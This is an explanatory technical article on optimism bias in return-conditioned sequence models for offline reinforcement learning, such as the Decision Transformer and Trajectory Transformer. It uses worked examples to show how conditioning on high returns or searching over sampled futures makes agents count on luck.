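# Optimism bias in sequence models for offline reinforcement learning

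## What does it mean to learn decisions by predicting sequences?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns to maximize the total reward. It usually learns by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it must learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes, with no further contact with the environment. In 2021, two teams proposed using a Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, for offline reinforcement learning. Their networks learn to continue recorded episodes much as a language model learns to continue a text.

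### States, actions and returns

Suppose a courier's van is at a depot with one parcel to deliver. The *state* is the van's situation, such as "at the depot" or "on the far bank of the river". The *action* is what the courier does next. After each action, the courier receives a numerical *reward*, losing one point for every ten minutes on the road and gaining ten points for handing over the parcel. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, which may be random, and π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s.

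Two routes lead to the customer. The van always loses 4 points on the ring road. The other route crosses a drawbridge, and the driver can't control whether the bridge is down. Suppose it is down four times in five, and otherwise the van waits in a queue and loses 6 extra points. Such probabilities are called the environment's *transition probabilities*, or its dynamics, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s.

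The sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode is a *trajectory*. This one comes from a day when the bridge was down:

| State | Action | Reward | Return-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Take the bridge | −2 | 7 |
| Far bank | Drive on | −1 | 9 |
| Customer's door | Hand over parcel | +10 | 10 |

The sum of the rewards over the episode, 7, is its *return*. The *return-to-go* in the last column is the sum from a given step onward. Many methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but this doesn't affect the argument here. On a day when the bridge is up, the return is 1. A driver who always takes the bridge earns 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8 points on average, and one who always takes the ring road earns 6. Reinforcement learning normally aims for the highest expected return, so the ring road is the slightly better choice.

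In the offline setting, the learner cannot practise and has only existing records to learn from, such as last year's driving logbook. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, call the unknown policy that generated such data the *behaviour policy*. In practice it is often a mixture of policies, as it would be if several drivers had kept the logbook. Offline learning is attractive because robotics, driving and healthcare already produce large records, while trial and error in those fields is expensive or dangerous.

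The simplest offline method is behaviour cloning, which predicts the logged action from the state and then takes the predicted action. It copies the drivers' behaviour, including their bad habits. To do better, a method must distinguish good logged actions from poor ones, and the established methods do this by estimating the value of each action.

### Using the return as an input

An alternative, called *return conditioning*, keeps the supervised prediction of behaviour cloning and adds the return to the model's inputs. The model learns which action went with which return, and the user then asks for a high return when running it. The idea is older than its Transformer versions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed that a learner should take rewards as commands ("get so much reward within so much time") instead of predicting them. For any two moments in the agent's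 past, the reward it collected between them becomes the command in a training example, and the action it took at the first moment becomes the correct answer. A trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million such examples.

Schmidhuber first described the method for deterministic environments, then suggested using commands based on expected rewards for probabilistic ones, because the same action in the same state can yield different rewards. The later sequence models did not adopt this suggestion.

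They adopted the Transformer, which takes a sequence of tokens as input and turns each one into a vector of numbers. At every position, a *self-attention* layer forms a weighted average of information from other positions, with larger weights where a "query" vector computed at this position matches a "key" vector computed at the other. A causal mask limits the average to the current and earlier positions, so the output at a position cannot depend on later tokens. Training adjusts the network until its outputs fit what came next in the data. The network thus learns what tends to follow a given sequence, and the procedure is not specific to language.

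### The Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) represents each trajectory as a repeating series of return-to-go, state and action tokens. For the courier, the series begins "7, depot, take the bridge, 9, far bank, drive on". The returns-to-go are available during training because the episodes are already over. The network receives the most recent K steps, or 3K tokens, with K between 5 and 50 depending on the task. Each kind of token has its own learned layer that converts it into a vector, and another vector marks the time step.

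The network predicts the action from its output at the state token, where it has access to the current return-to-go and everything before it. For discrete actions, the training loss is cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the logged action. For continuous actions, such as motor forces, it is the squared difference between the predicted and logged actions. The loss covers only actions, because Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns and found no improvement. The Decision Transformer is therefore in effect a policy with two extra inputs, a history and a return. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as essentially one round of Schmidhuber's method, which in full would then collect new data with the new policy and train again.

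To use the model, a person chooses a *target return*. The network outputs an action based on that target and the starting state, and the environment then gives a reward and a new state. The program subtracts the reward from the target before the next step. With a target of 7 and a first reward of −2, the courier's next target is 9. Bista's textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the target as a remaining budget.

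The results then depend on the target return the user starts with, which Chen and colleagues chose by rule of thumb. On Atari games, they used either roughly the highest return in the dataset (20 for Pong) or about five times that (2,500 for Qbert). For simulated robots, they used the return of an expert policy, except on one task where half of that worked better. Achieved returns followed the targets closely on several tasks, so the target can be used to control performance. But Bista warns that a high target return is not a "safety certificate", because it does not show that the chosen action is safe or even feasible.

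### The Trajectory Transformer

Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, went further and had the network predict every element of the trajectory. Their network is a full *joint model* of states, actions and rewards, which it treats as a single stream of data.

A language-model architecture works with a finite vocabulary, so the Trajectory Transformer first divides each continuous quantity into bins. The bins either have equal width or, in the quantile scheme, hold equal shares of the data. Each dimension of the state and of the action becomes its own token, so a robot with 11 state readings and 3 motor commands takes 15 tokens per time step, counting the reward. Training maximizes the sum of the log-probabilities of all these tokens, each conditional on everything before it. For offline reinforcement learning, each time step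 gets one more token, a discounted reward-to-go.

The network only generates plausible episodes, so choosing an action requires a search. Janner and colleagues adapted *beam search*, a standard procedure for generating text, which extends several partial sequences in parallel and keeps only the best few at each step. Their version samples likely continuations from the model and keeps those with the highest sum of predicted reward so far and predicted reward-to-go, whereas text generation keeps the most probable. The program executes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, then searches again from the resulting state. The search ranks whole continuations, which include the environment's predicted responses as well as the agent's actions.

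Janner and colleagues stress that sampling actions from the same model as states keeps the search near actions that occur in the data, where the model's predictions are somewhat reliable. But this approach is slow, since choosing one action could take several seconds.

### Chance, opponents and the early benchmarks

How much this can go wrong depends on the environment. In a *deterministic environment*, each action in a given state has exactly one outcome, as it would if the courier's bridge were fixed in place. In a *stochastic environment*, the same action in the same state can have different outcomes by chance. An *adversarial environment* contains another agent that acts to lower the learner's return, such as a rival firm that raises the bridge whenever it sees the van coming. The average over past crossings is a poor guide against such a rival, and a cautious driver would choose by *maximin*,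 taking the action whose worst possible outcome is best.

A situation can also seem random to an agent that sees only part of it. The bridge may run on a strict timetable, but its timing is random to a driver who doesn't know the timetable. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) argue in *OGBench* that virtually every real environment is stochastic for this reason.

In 2021, the usual benchmark was D4RL, a collection of datasets released by Fu and colleagues. Both Transformer papers used its locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots called Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d learn to move from records of policies of varying skill. The "medium" data, for instance, are a million steps from a policy whose training was stopped early. D4RL's designers chose tasks and data to cover many difficulties, including narrow coverage, sparse rewards and partial observability, but they did not list random dynamics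 among them.

Atari is a similar case. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that the standard Atari test bed was fully deterministic and started every game in the same state, so an agent could score highly by memorising one good series of moves. The paper introduced "sticky actions", which add mild randomness by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action in place of the new one. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework, switches sticky actions on by default. In its experiments, they changed the scores of two well-known agents but preserved the qualitative differences between them.

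The new methods did well on such tasks. Janner and colleagues report average scores over nine D4RL locomotion datasets, where an expert policy scores 100, of 78.9 for the Trajectory Transformer with quantile bins, 74.7 for the Decision Transformer, 77.6 for Conservative Q-Learning (a leading value-based method) and 47.7 for behaviour cloning. On Atari, the Decision Transformer was competitive with Conservative Q-Learning in three of four games and far behind in Qbert.

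These scores could not have revealed a weakness in handling chance. If the dynamics are deterministic, repeating the actions of a high-return episode from the same start will earn the same return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives this as the reason why most offline benchmarks kept the limitation "well-hidden". Copying the most successful episodes is a sound strategy when their success is repeatable, and a check in the original Decision Transformer paper fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues cloned only the top tenth of the data by episode return, and this averaged 56.7 over eight simulated-robot datasets, six of them from D4RL, against the Decision Transformer's 56.1. They left stochastic settings to future work and suggested conditioning on a distribution of returns.

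Testing has since improved, though unevenly. Park and colleagues' benchmark for agents that must reach a given goal state includes mazes with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit. One exit is a dead end, which penalises "lucky" optimism, as *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) notes. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the number of active teleporters from none to four to adjust the amount of chance. The older tasks are still widely available. The public library described in *Minari* (2026) hosts 338 datasets, of which 31 belong to its D4RL collection and 57 are for Atari games.

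In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) use *optimism bias* to mean preferring an action because it can lead to a high return, even though its expected or worst-case return is lower than another action's. A courier with this bias takes the drawbridge because the logbook shows 7 points for it, even though he would earn a certain 6 on the ring road and only 5.8 on average, and 1 at worst, on the bridge.

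## How do these models come to count on luck?

A return-conditioned model learns which actions accompanied which returns. A high return may come from a good action or from luck, and the model has no input that separates the two. In the courier's logbook, only the episodes that went over the drawbridge returned 7 points, so a model with a target of 7 always chooses the bridge, even on days when it turns out to be up. The Trajectory Transformer has no target return, but its search can make the same mistake by favouring predicted episodes in which chance events turned out well.

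### What return conditioning learns

Write b(a | s) for the probability that the behaviour policy chose action a in state s. Let R be the return-to-go from that state. P(R | s, a) is then the probability of collecting exactly R after taking action a and continuing as the behaviour policy does, and P(R | s) is the same probability averaged over the behaviour policy's actions. There are two ways to write the probability that an episode passing through s contains both the action a and the return R:

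b(a | s) × P(R | s, a) = P(R | s) × P(a | s, R)

Dividing both sides by P(R | s) gives Bayes' rule for the action:

P(a | s, R) = b(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

The network learns the left-hand side, P(a | s, R). Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies, so training converges to this distribution given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. (With the squared-error loss for continuous actions, the network learns the distribution's mean.) *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula and describes the result as the behaviour policy reweighted by the distribution of future returns.

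The denominator is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to one. An action therefore becomes more or less likely than it was in the data according to its chance of hitting the target, P(R | s, a), and not its expected return.

The action most likely to reach a target return can have the lower average return. In one of the examples by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers filled in, one action always returns 0.99, while the other returns 1 once in a hundred tries and otherwise 0. Both appear equally often in the data. Because the first action never returns exactly 1, a target of 1 gives it a weight of zero, and the model always chooses the second, for an average return of 0.01. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a high target selects actions whose returns have a high upper tail, which is a different problem from finding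 those with a high expected return.

If the return can only be 0 or 1, the chance of a 1 equals the expected return, and the weights at least rank the actions correctly. Russo (2026) analyses this case in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* and warns that filtering for successful episodes selects "lucky draws" from the environment as well as the agent's actions. A policy trained on those episodes can imitate the actions but not re-create the luck, so the states it reaches will match those in the successful episodes only if the environment is deterministic.

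### A bet against a safe choice

An environment with one starting state and four end states is enough to produce the error. Action a1 leads to a return of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and action a2 leads to a return of 6 or 4 with equal probability. The expected return is therefore 0 for a1 and 5 for a2. Suppose the behaviour policy chose each action half the time, so that the four returns are equally common in the data and average 2.5.

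With a target of 10, P(10 | a1) is 1/2 and P(10 | a2) is 0. Bayes' rule gives

P(a1 | 10) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/4) = 1

so the model takes a1 with certainty and earns 0 on average. It would have earned 2.5 by copying the data and 5 by always choosing a2. The same calculation for the other returns in the data gives the following results:

| Target return | Chance after a1 | Chance after a2 | Action taken | Average return received |
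|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2 | 0 | a1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/2 | a2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | a2 | 5 |
| −10 | 1/2 | 0 | a1 | 0 |

A user who asks for a return of 4 gets a higher return than one who asks for 10. The highest and lowest targets also produce the same behaviour, because the same action leads to both the best and the worst outcomes.

In this example a modest target solves the problem completely, because each return follows only one of the actions. Paster and colleagues constructed a gambling game where a modest target is not enough, because two actions can produce the same return. One action always pays 1. A second is a gamble that pays 1 or loses 6 with equal chance, for an average of −2.5. A third is a gamble for higher stakes that never pays exactly 1. The best policy is to take the sure payment every time, which always returns 1, so 1 looks like the ideal target.

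Suppose again that the data contain all the actions equally often. The sure action hits the target with probability 1, the small gamble with probability 1/2 and the large gamble with probability 0. After rescaling, the model takes the sure action two times in three and the small gamble one time in three. Its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

The model loses money even when it is conditioned on a return of 1, which one action guarantees. Sure payments and winning small gambles both ended with a return of 1, so conditioning on 1 mixes them together. The losing small gambles ended with −6, so conditioning on 1 excludes them, and the remaining episodes contain no evidence that the small gamble is dangerous.

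The size of the loss depends on the behaviour policy. If the people who produced the data had taken the small gamble 80% of the time and the sure payment only 10% of the time, a model given the same target would gamble in four cases out of five, and its average return would fall to −1.8.

### Why more data does not help

A thousand episodes of the gambling game would contain about 333 sure payments and 167 winning small gambles, so a third of the episodes with a return of 1 involved a gamble. A billion episodes would contain the same proportion. More data reduces the random error in the network's estimate of P(a | s, R), but an agent that acts on the exact probabilities would still gamble a third of the time. The network's predictions can be perfectly accurate for the recorded episodes and still make a poor policy.

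A larger or better network doesn't change this, since the derivation assumed a perfect one. The error doesn't depend on the Transformer either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a method called RvS that predicts actions from the state and the desired return with a small, ordinary neural network. RvS matches the Decision Transformer on most of the D4RL locomotion datasets with a small fraction of the parameters, which suggests that most of the performance of both methods comes from return conditioning. The formula applies equally to both, so RvS makes the same error.

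Recording more information in each episode can help where adding more episodes cannot. If the courier's logbook recorded the bridge's position at departure, and the bridge stayed put until the van arrived, the state would determine the outcome of each route and the model could learn to predict it. This only works for events that the agent can observe before it acts. A more detailed log would not help the model predict a coin toss that happens after the decision.

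### Why choosing another target is an unreliable cure

The target return is the only setting a user can change without retraining, so it is natural to try tuning it. Villaflor and colleagues observe that in practice a high target makes the agent aggressive and a low one makes it cautious, and they describe choosing between them as an open problem for the method. The examples above show several reasons why this choice is hard.

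The usual rule of thumb is to set the target near the highest return in the dataset. This is sensible when good actions produced that return, but in the five-state example it gives a target of 10, which selects the worse action. If the target is higher than any episode's return, P(R | s) is zero and Bayes' rule is undefined, so the action depends on how the network extrapolates. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the achieved return typically follows the target up to about the dataset's maximum and then drops sharply. Data quality and network architecture both affect how reliably it follows the target.

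Setting the target to the best policy's average return seems better, but it does not always work. It works for the courier, where a target of 6 makes the model always take the ring road because the bridge never returns exactly 6. In the five-state example, the best policy averages 5, but no episode ever returned 5, so the model would have to interpolate. It would probably choose correctly there, because the neighbouring returns of 4 and 6 both happen to belong to a2. In the gambling game, the model fails even though the best policy's return is in the data. A user would also need to know the best achievable average for every starting state, which amounts to estimating values, the step that return conditioning was supposed to avoid.

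Low targets have a different drawback. An episode can return little because of bad luck or bad decisions, and conditioning on a low return makes the model favour the actions taken in either case. In the courier example, the only recorded days with 1 point are those when the bridge was raised, so a model asked for 1 point takes the bridge instead of driving cautiously.

Sometimes no target works at all. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the only possible returns are 0 and 1. Suppose that a good action pays 1 nine times in ten, a bad one pays 1 once in ten, and the behaviour policy chose the good action only 10% of the time. With a target of 1, the two actions get equal weight:

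- good action: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- bad action: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

The model therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, where the best policy would average 0.9. With a target of 0, the only other return in the data, it picks the bad action about 99% of the time. Strictly speaking this isn't optimism, because the weight favours the better action by nine to one, but that isn't enough to outweigh the behaviour policy's preference for the bad one. If the good action always paid 1 and the bad one never did, a model given a target of 1 would never pick the bad action.

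### How beam search chooses among possible futures

The Trajectory Transformer needs no target because it searches for the continuation with the highest predicted return. The number of continuations grows exponentially with length, so it can't examine them all, and *Portfolio Beam Search* (2025) notes that finding the exact best one is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. The model instead uses beam search, which keeps only a limited number of partial sequences as it extends them. In the settings given in *Beam Search Description*, a project note by the Trajectory Transformer's developers, each token has 100 possible values and the search has room for 256 sequences. It can keep every first token but must cut the 10,000 possible pairs down to 256. A plan of ten time steps for the Hopper robot is 160 tokens long.

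The code that Janner and colleagues released, *trajectory transformer* (2021), carries out the reward-ranked search as follows with its default settings:

1. Take up to five recent time steps and the current state as input, and make 128 copies.
2. Duplicate each copy, and sample an action for each of the resulting 256 from the model.
3. Predict the immediate reward and the reward-to-go that follow each action.
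4. Score each sequence by its predicted rewards so far plus the latest reward-to-go, with a discount on later amounts.
5. Keep the 128 sequences with the highest scores.
6. Let the model fill in the next state of each sequence, and return to step 2 until the plan covers 15 time steps.

The problem comes from combining steps 5 and 6. The agent chooses the actions in a sequence, but the environment determines the states, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. If the environment is random, the model should fill in different next states for different copies, some favourable and some unfavourable. The next round of pruning then discards the copies with unfavourable states, so the survivors show each action followed by the state that suits it best.

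In the five-state example, a search that keeps every continuation produces four sequences: a1 with 10, a1 with −10, a2 with 6 and a2 with 4. The first has the highest score, so the program executes a1. In the real environment, it receives 10 or −10 with equal chance.

Villaflor and colleagues compare the ways in which a planner can treat a branch that the environment controls. Standard reinforcement learning averages over the branches, and methods for adversarial games take the minimum. Naive beam search is "analogous to maximum". With G(a, s′) for the return when action a leads to state s′, the rules are:

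- beam search over sampled states: choose a to maximise max over s′ of G(a, s′)
- expected value: choose a to maximise the average over s′ of G(a, s′)
- maximin: choose a to maximise min over s′ of G(a, s′)

| Rule | Value of a1 | Value of a2 | Action taken | Average return received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | 6 | a1 | 0 |
| Expected value | 0 | 5 | a2 | 5 |
| Maximin | −10 | 4 | a2 | 5 |

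Expected value and maximin agree here, but they can differ. If a1 returned 30 or −10, its expected return would be 10, and an agent that maximises the average should take it, while a maximin agent would still prefer a2. Expected value is the right rule if chance controls the branch, and maximin is right if an opponent does. Choosing by the maximum is right only if the environment always produces the branch that is best for the agent, or if there is just one branch, in which case all the rules agree.

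In one driving example, another vehicle may either speed through or slow to a stop, and the agent's car cannot control which happens. A search that maximises over both cars' behaviour can choose a plan that is safe only if the other driver gives way.

### What the published settings do

The default configuration of *trajectory transformer* is less optimistic than this description suggests. It scores sequences by the mean of the predicted reward and reward-to-go, so chance in the reward itself averages out. If the five-state example gave its reward immediately after the action, the search would compare 0 with 5 and correctly choose a2. The configuration also fills in only the most likely value of each part of the next state. Janner and colleagues list the same setting in their paper, sampling actions from the most likely 20% of tokens but decoding the next state greedily. The search therefore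 branches over the agent's actions but hardly at all over possible next states.

This replaces the best case with the most likely case, which is a different error. The courier's bridge is down four times in five, so any sequence that takes the bridge and survives the first pruning continues with the courier on the far bank. That plan has a return of 7, which beats the ring road's 6, but it ignores the 20% chance of a queue. If the bridge were down only two times in five, the same search would treat the queue as certain. The search ignores rare windfalls as well as rare disasters, so its estimate can be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

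On the deterministic benchmarks of 2021, the search needed only one predicted next state. A user who moves to a random environment might reasonably sample several to represent chance more faithfully, but the search then ranks each action by the best outcome among its samples. This bias grows with the number of samples. If an action has a 1% chance of a windfall, 256 independent samples of what follows will include at least one windfall 92% of the time, and the search will rank the action by that windfall.

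### How the error grows over longer episodes

A single lucky branch distorts only one decision, but the distortions add up in longer episodes because the search can assume good luck at every step. Consider a game of ten steps, each of which offers either a sure 0.5 points or a fair bet that wins or loses 1 point. The policy with the highest average return always takes the sure points and earns 5.

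A beam search that considers every outcome extends each sequence with a sure 0.5, a won bet and a lost bet. The won bet has the highest score at every step, so even a beam of width one finds the sequence of ten wins. The search predicts a return of 10 and places the bet. If it loses, it plans again and predicts nine wins in the remaining nine steps. It bets ten times and receives 0 on average. Ten wins in a row happen once in 1,024 games. For a game of H steps, the prediction is H, the average result is 0 and the safe policy earns H/2. Both the overestimate and the shortfall relative to the safe policy therefore grow in proportion to H.

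Return conditioning with a target of 10 behaves the same way, since only ten winning bets add up to 10. With a target of 5, the model may still bet even though ten sure payments guarantee that return, because many mixtures of won bets, lost bets and sure payments also add up to 5. If the behaviour policy bet half the time, only about one in 58 of the episodes that returned 5 contained no bets, and the model bets on the first step with a probability of about 43%.

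The rule for updating the target then makes the problem worse, because a loss raises the amount still to be collected. After two lost bets, the target is 7 points in eight steps. Reaching it takes six winning bets and two sure payments, so the model now bets with a probability of 75%. After a third loss, the target is 8 points in seven steps, which is impossible and therefore appears nowhere in the model's data. The model acts like a gambler who takes more risk to win back losses, although the sure payments are still available and are still the better choice.

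The ten-step game also shows how a larger dataset can worsen the bias. With the same behaviour policy, ten wins in a row occur about once in a million episodes. Such a run is almost certainly missing from a dataset of a thousand episodes but probably present in one of several million. A user who sets the target at the highest recorded return would choose a higher target with the larger dataset, only because more episodes give more chances for a lucky run.

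### Filtering out improbable futures

Discarding continuations to which the model assigns a low probability limits the error. In the ten-step game, with data from a policy that bet half the time, the sequence of ten wins has a probability of about one in a million under the model. If the search rejects every sequence with a probability below 1 in 10,000, the best remaining plan contains three won bets and seven sure payments. Its predicted score is 6.5 points and it would earn 3.5 on average, compared with 10 and 0 for the plan chosen without a cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 in 2,000, only the plan of ten sure payments remains, and its predicted score of 5 is correct.

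However, a filter of this kind does not help in the five-state example. The returns of 10, −10, 6 and 4 are equally probable, so no probability cutoff removes the lucky outcome and keeps the others. Filtering works when lucky outcomes are rare, but the bias can also arise when a lucky outcome is as likely as an unlucky one.

The filter also cannot distinguish plans that rely on luck from plans that the behaviour policy seldom followed. The probability of a continuation is the product of how often the policy chose the actions and how often the environment responded that way. If the policy chose an action one time in twenty and the outcome is certain, the probability is 0.05. It is also 0.05 if the policy chose the action half the time and the plan needs a lucky outcome that happens one time in ten, although the first plan is reliable and the second is not.

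As the cutoff rises, the search therefore keeps only what the behaviour policy usually did. In the limiting case, which Janner and colleagues describe as another use of their model, beam search looks for the most probable sequence and ignores reward. This is imitation learning, and if the search predicts only the next action, it becomes ordinary behaviour cloning. The outcome is only as good as the people or programs being imitated, and with data from expert policies, average scores were 104% on Hopper and 109% on Walker2d, where 100% is the expert's level.

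A probability cutoff can fail badly on data from habitual gamblers. If the behaviour policy in the ten-step game bet 90% of the time, ten wins in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 2,900, and ten sure payments a probability of 1 in 10 billion. The cutoff of 1 in 10,000 that improved the plan before would now remove every sequence with even one sure payment but keep the ten wins, so the search would again predict 10 and receive 0. A filter would have to score the environment's moves separately from the agent's to remove the luck and keep unusual but sound decisions.

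## Is modelling states and actions together the cause?

Optimism bias arises when a method conditions on the return or searches for a high one, and a method can do either with or without a joint model of states and actions. Villaflor and colleagues instead attribute the bias to joint modelling. They argue that because the Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer treat states and actions as a single stream, both "struggle to disentangle the effects of the policy and world dynamics" on the return. They are right that a return mixes the effects of the agent's choices with the effects of chance. If joint modelling were the cause, training two separate models would fix the bias, and any system that generates actions and future states together might have it, including many robot models of 2026.

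### What conditioning does to a trajectory

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its elements, each given everything before it. Write h for the history up to the current state s. Suppose that all episodes start in the same state, and that the states and actions determine the rewards. Among the recorded episodes that returned R, a trajectory then has the probability

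P(trajectory | R) = product over all steps of P(a | h, R) × P(s′ | h, a, R)

The action terms, P(a | h, R), form a policy that the agent can carry out. The transition terms, P(s′ | h, a, R), describe how the environment responded in episodes that ended with R. The agent cannot carry these out, and the environment keeps responding with p(s′ | s, a) whatever target the user picks. An agent that follows the action terms therefore produces trajectories with the probability

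P_real(trajectory) = product over all steps of P(a | h, R) × p(s′ | s, a)

Bayes' rule links the two kinds of transition term:

P(s′ | h, a, R) = p(s′ | s, a) × P(R | h, a, s′) / P(R | h, a)

Conditioning the dynamics on the target R makes a next state more probable if it raises the chance of reaching R, and less probable if it lowers that chance.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the resulting gap between predicted and real trajectories. It is the average logarithm of the ratio P(trajectory | R) / P_real(trajectory), taken over predicted trajectories, and its unit is the bit if the logarithm has base 2. The action terms are the same in both products, so they cancel:

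KL(predicted ‖ real) = sum over all steps of the average of KL( P(s′ | h, a, R) ‖ p(s′ | s, a) )

The whole gap comes from the transition terms. In a deterministic environment, every one of them is zero.

In the five-state example with a target of 10, the predicted trajectory is always a1 followed by the state worth 10. That state actually follows a1 only half the time, so the divergence is log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit. In the ten-step game, predicting ten straight wins gives a divergence of 10 bits. If the divergence is D bits, the agent hits its target with a probability of at least 2 to the power −D, which is 1/2 in the five-state example and 1/1,024 in the ten-step game.

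| Example | Target | Divergence in bits | Chance of hitting the target | Average return | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five states | 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 5 |
| Five states | 6 | 1 | 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
| Courier | 7 | 0.32 | 4/5 | 5.8 | 6 |
| Gambling game | 1 | 0.33 | 5/6 | −0.17 | 1 |

The divergence measures how much luck is built into a prediction, but not how many points the agent loses by relying on it. The prediction for a target of 6 includes as much luck as the one for a target of 10, yet the target of 6 leads to the best action. The courier and the gambler assume about the same amount of luck, but the courier loses 0.2 points as a result and the gambler loses more than one.

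### One trained model, several decisions

This algebra doesn't depend on how a network stores the probabilities, and a joint model can store the right ones. A model that predicts each token from the tokens before it has separate outputs for actions and for next states. In the five-state example, Villaflor and colleagues expect the Trajectory Transformer to predict every transition correctly. The error comes from how the search uses those predictions. A different planner would choose correctly if it wrote a1 into the stream, sampled many next states from the same network, averaged their returns, and did the same for a2.

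Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves a general version of this for exact models. A joint distribution of actions and futures also determines the distribution of futures given each action the behaviour policy sometimes took. A planner can use the joint distribution to compare actions by fixing each candidate action, which Yu calls clamping.

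The Trajectory Transformer puts the reward-to-go token before the next state in the sequence, so it predicts the next state given a return, which is the tilted term from the formula above. This causes no optimism bias when the model samples the returns itself, because high and low returns and the states that go with them then occur in the right proportions. But if a search keeps only the sequences with high sampled returns, the model predicts lucky next states for them.

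In a small driving experiment by Villaflor and colleagues, the results depended heavily on how each model was used. A car follows another car that either brakes hard or speeds up, with equal probability. With its default search settings, the Trajectory Transformer never crashed, but it scored about the same as behaviour cloning (58.8 against 58.0). When the experimenters relaxed the filter on improbable sequences, its average score rose to 67.3, but it crashed in about 8% of trials. The Decision Transformer crashed in half of the trials when its target was the highest return in the data, and in none when its target was the average return of the best controller in the data. For each model, only the search settings or the target changed between runs.

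The Decision Transformer also counts against the simple claim that modelling states and actions together causes the bias. It outputs only actions, so it has no predicted states to confuse with them, yet it is still biased. Villaflor and colleagues say that any return-conditioned method is biased too. The dynamics affect the Decision Transformer through the returns in its training data, which depend partly on luck.

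Joint modelling without any target is not optimistic either. Suppose a model first samples a future in its natural proportion and then samples an action that goes with that future. Yu shows that this two-stage procedure reproduces the behaviour policy exactly, because summing over the futures gives back the plain probability of the action:

sum over futures y of P(y | h) × P(a | h, y) = P(a | h)

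In the five-state example, such a model would take a1 half the time and earn 2.5, the same as the data. This result assumes perfect training and unbiased sampling, and it fails if the program picks the most attractive future. Joint modelling is therefore not the cause of the bias, since a joint model can be free of it and a model that predicts only actions can have it.

### One operation for two kinds of variable

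Villaflor and colleagues also give a narrower diagnosis, which holds up better. They argue that a planner often needs to treat the agent's actions and the environment's responses differently. Return conditioning and naive beam search both select for high returns over the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions, but this selection makes sense only for the actions.

To avoid the bias, a method has to hold the dynamics fixed while it determines which actions are good. Discarding the tilted transition terms afterwards is not enough. The Decision Transformer never computes those terms, but its action probabilities are still the ones that would be appropriate under tilted dynamics.

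An older line of research called *control as inference*, which treats choosing actions as a probability problem, shows the difference this makes. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds a yes-or-no variable to every step, marking whether the step was "optimal". The probability of a yes is exp(r), where r is the reward. (Subtracting a constant from all rewards keeps this below 1 and changes nothing else.) Conditioning on a yes at every step multiplies each trajectory's probability by the exponential of its return. As Russo points out, this is softer than conditioning on success, because it reweights all trajectories instead of discarding the failures.

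In Levine's framework, the policy and the dynamics are separate factors from the start, and no neural network merges them. Exact conditioning is optimistic all the same. With V(s′) for the value of the next state, the value of an action comes out as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log( average over s′ of exp(V(s′)) )

One very good outcome can dominate an average of exponentials, however bad the others are. For the five-state example, the values are:

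- a1: log(½ × e¹⁰ + ½ × e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 9.31
- a2: log(½ × e⁶ + ½ × e⁴) ≈ 5.43

The policy chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q), so it takes a1 about 98% of the time and earns 0.1 on average.

Levine explains that the calculation in effect lets the agent control the dynamics as well as its actions, subject to a penalty, a KL divergence, that grows with the departure from the true dynamics. Turning a1's coin toss into a certain win incurs a penalty of one bit, which is 0.69 in the natural units of this formula, and 10 − 0.69 gives the 9.31 above. That penalty is too small to stop the agent from assuming a win, but it matters more when rewards are small. If all rewards in the example were a tenth as large, the values would be 0.43 for a1 and 0.51 for a2, which ranks the actions correctly, though the policy would then choose a2 only 52% of the time.

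Levine's correction forces the dynamics to stay as they are. It looks for the policy whose real trajectories come closest to the conditioned ones, an approach known as variational inference. The value of an action then becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average over s′ of V(s′)

This gives 0 for a1 and 5 for a2, so the policy takes a2 more than 99% of the time and earns 4.97. The rewards, dynamics and optimality variables are the same as before. The only change is that the dynamics can no longer be altered, so the result is good evidence for the narrower diagnosis. As Russo describes, though, this change turns the problem from simple conditioning into control, and solving it takes dynamic programming or repeated policy improvement.

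### Models that are optimistic on purpose

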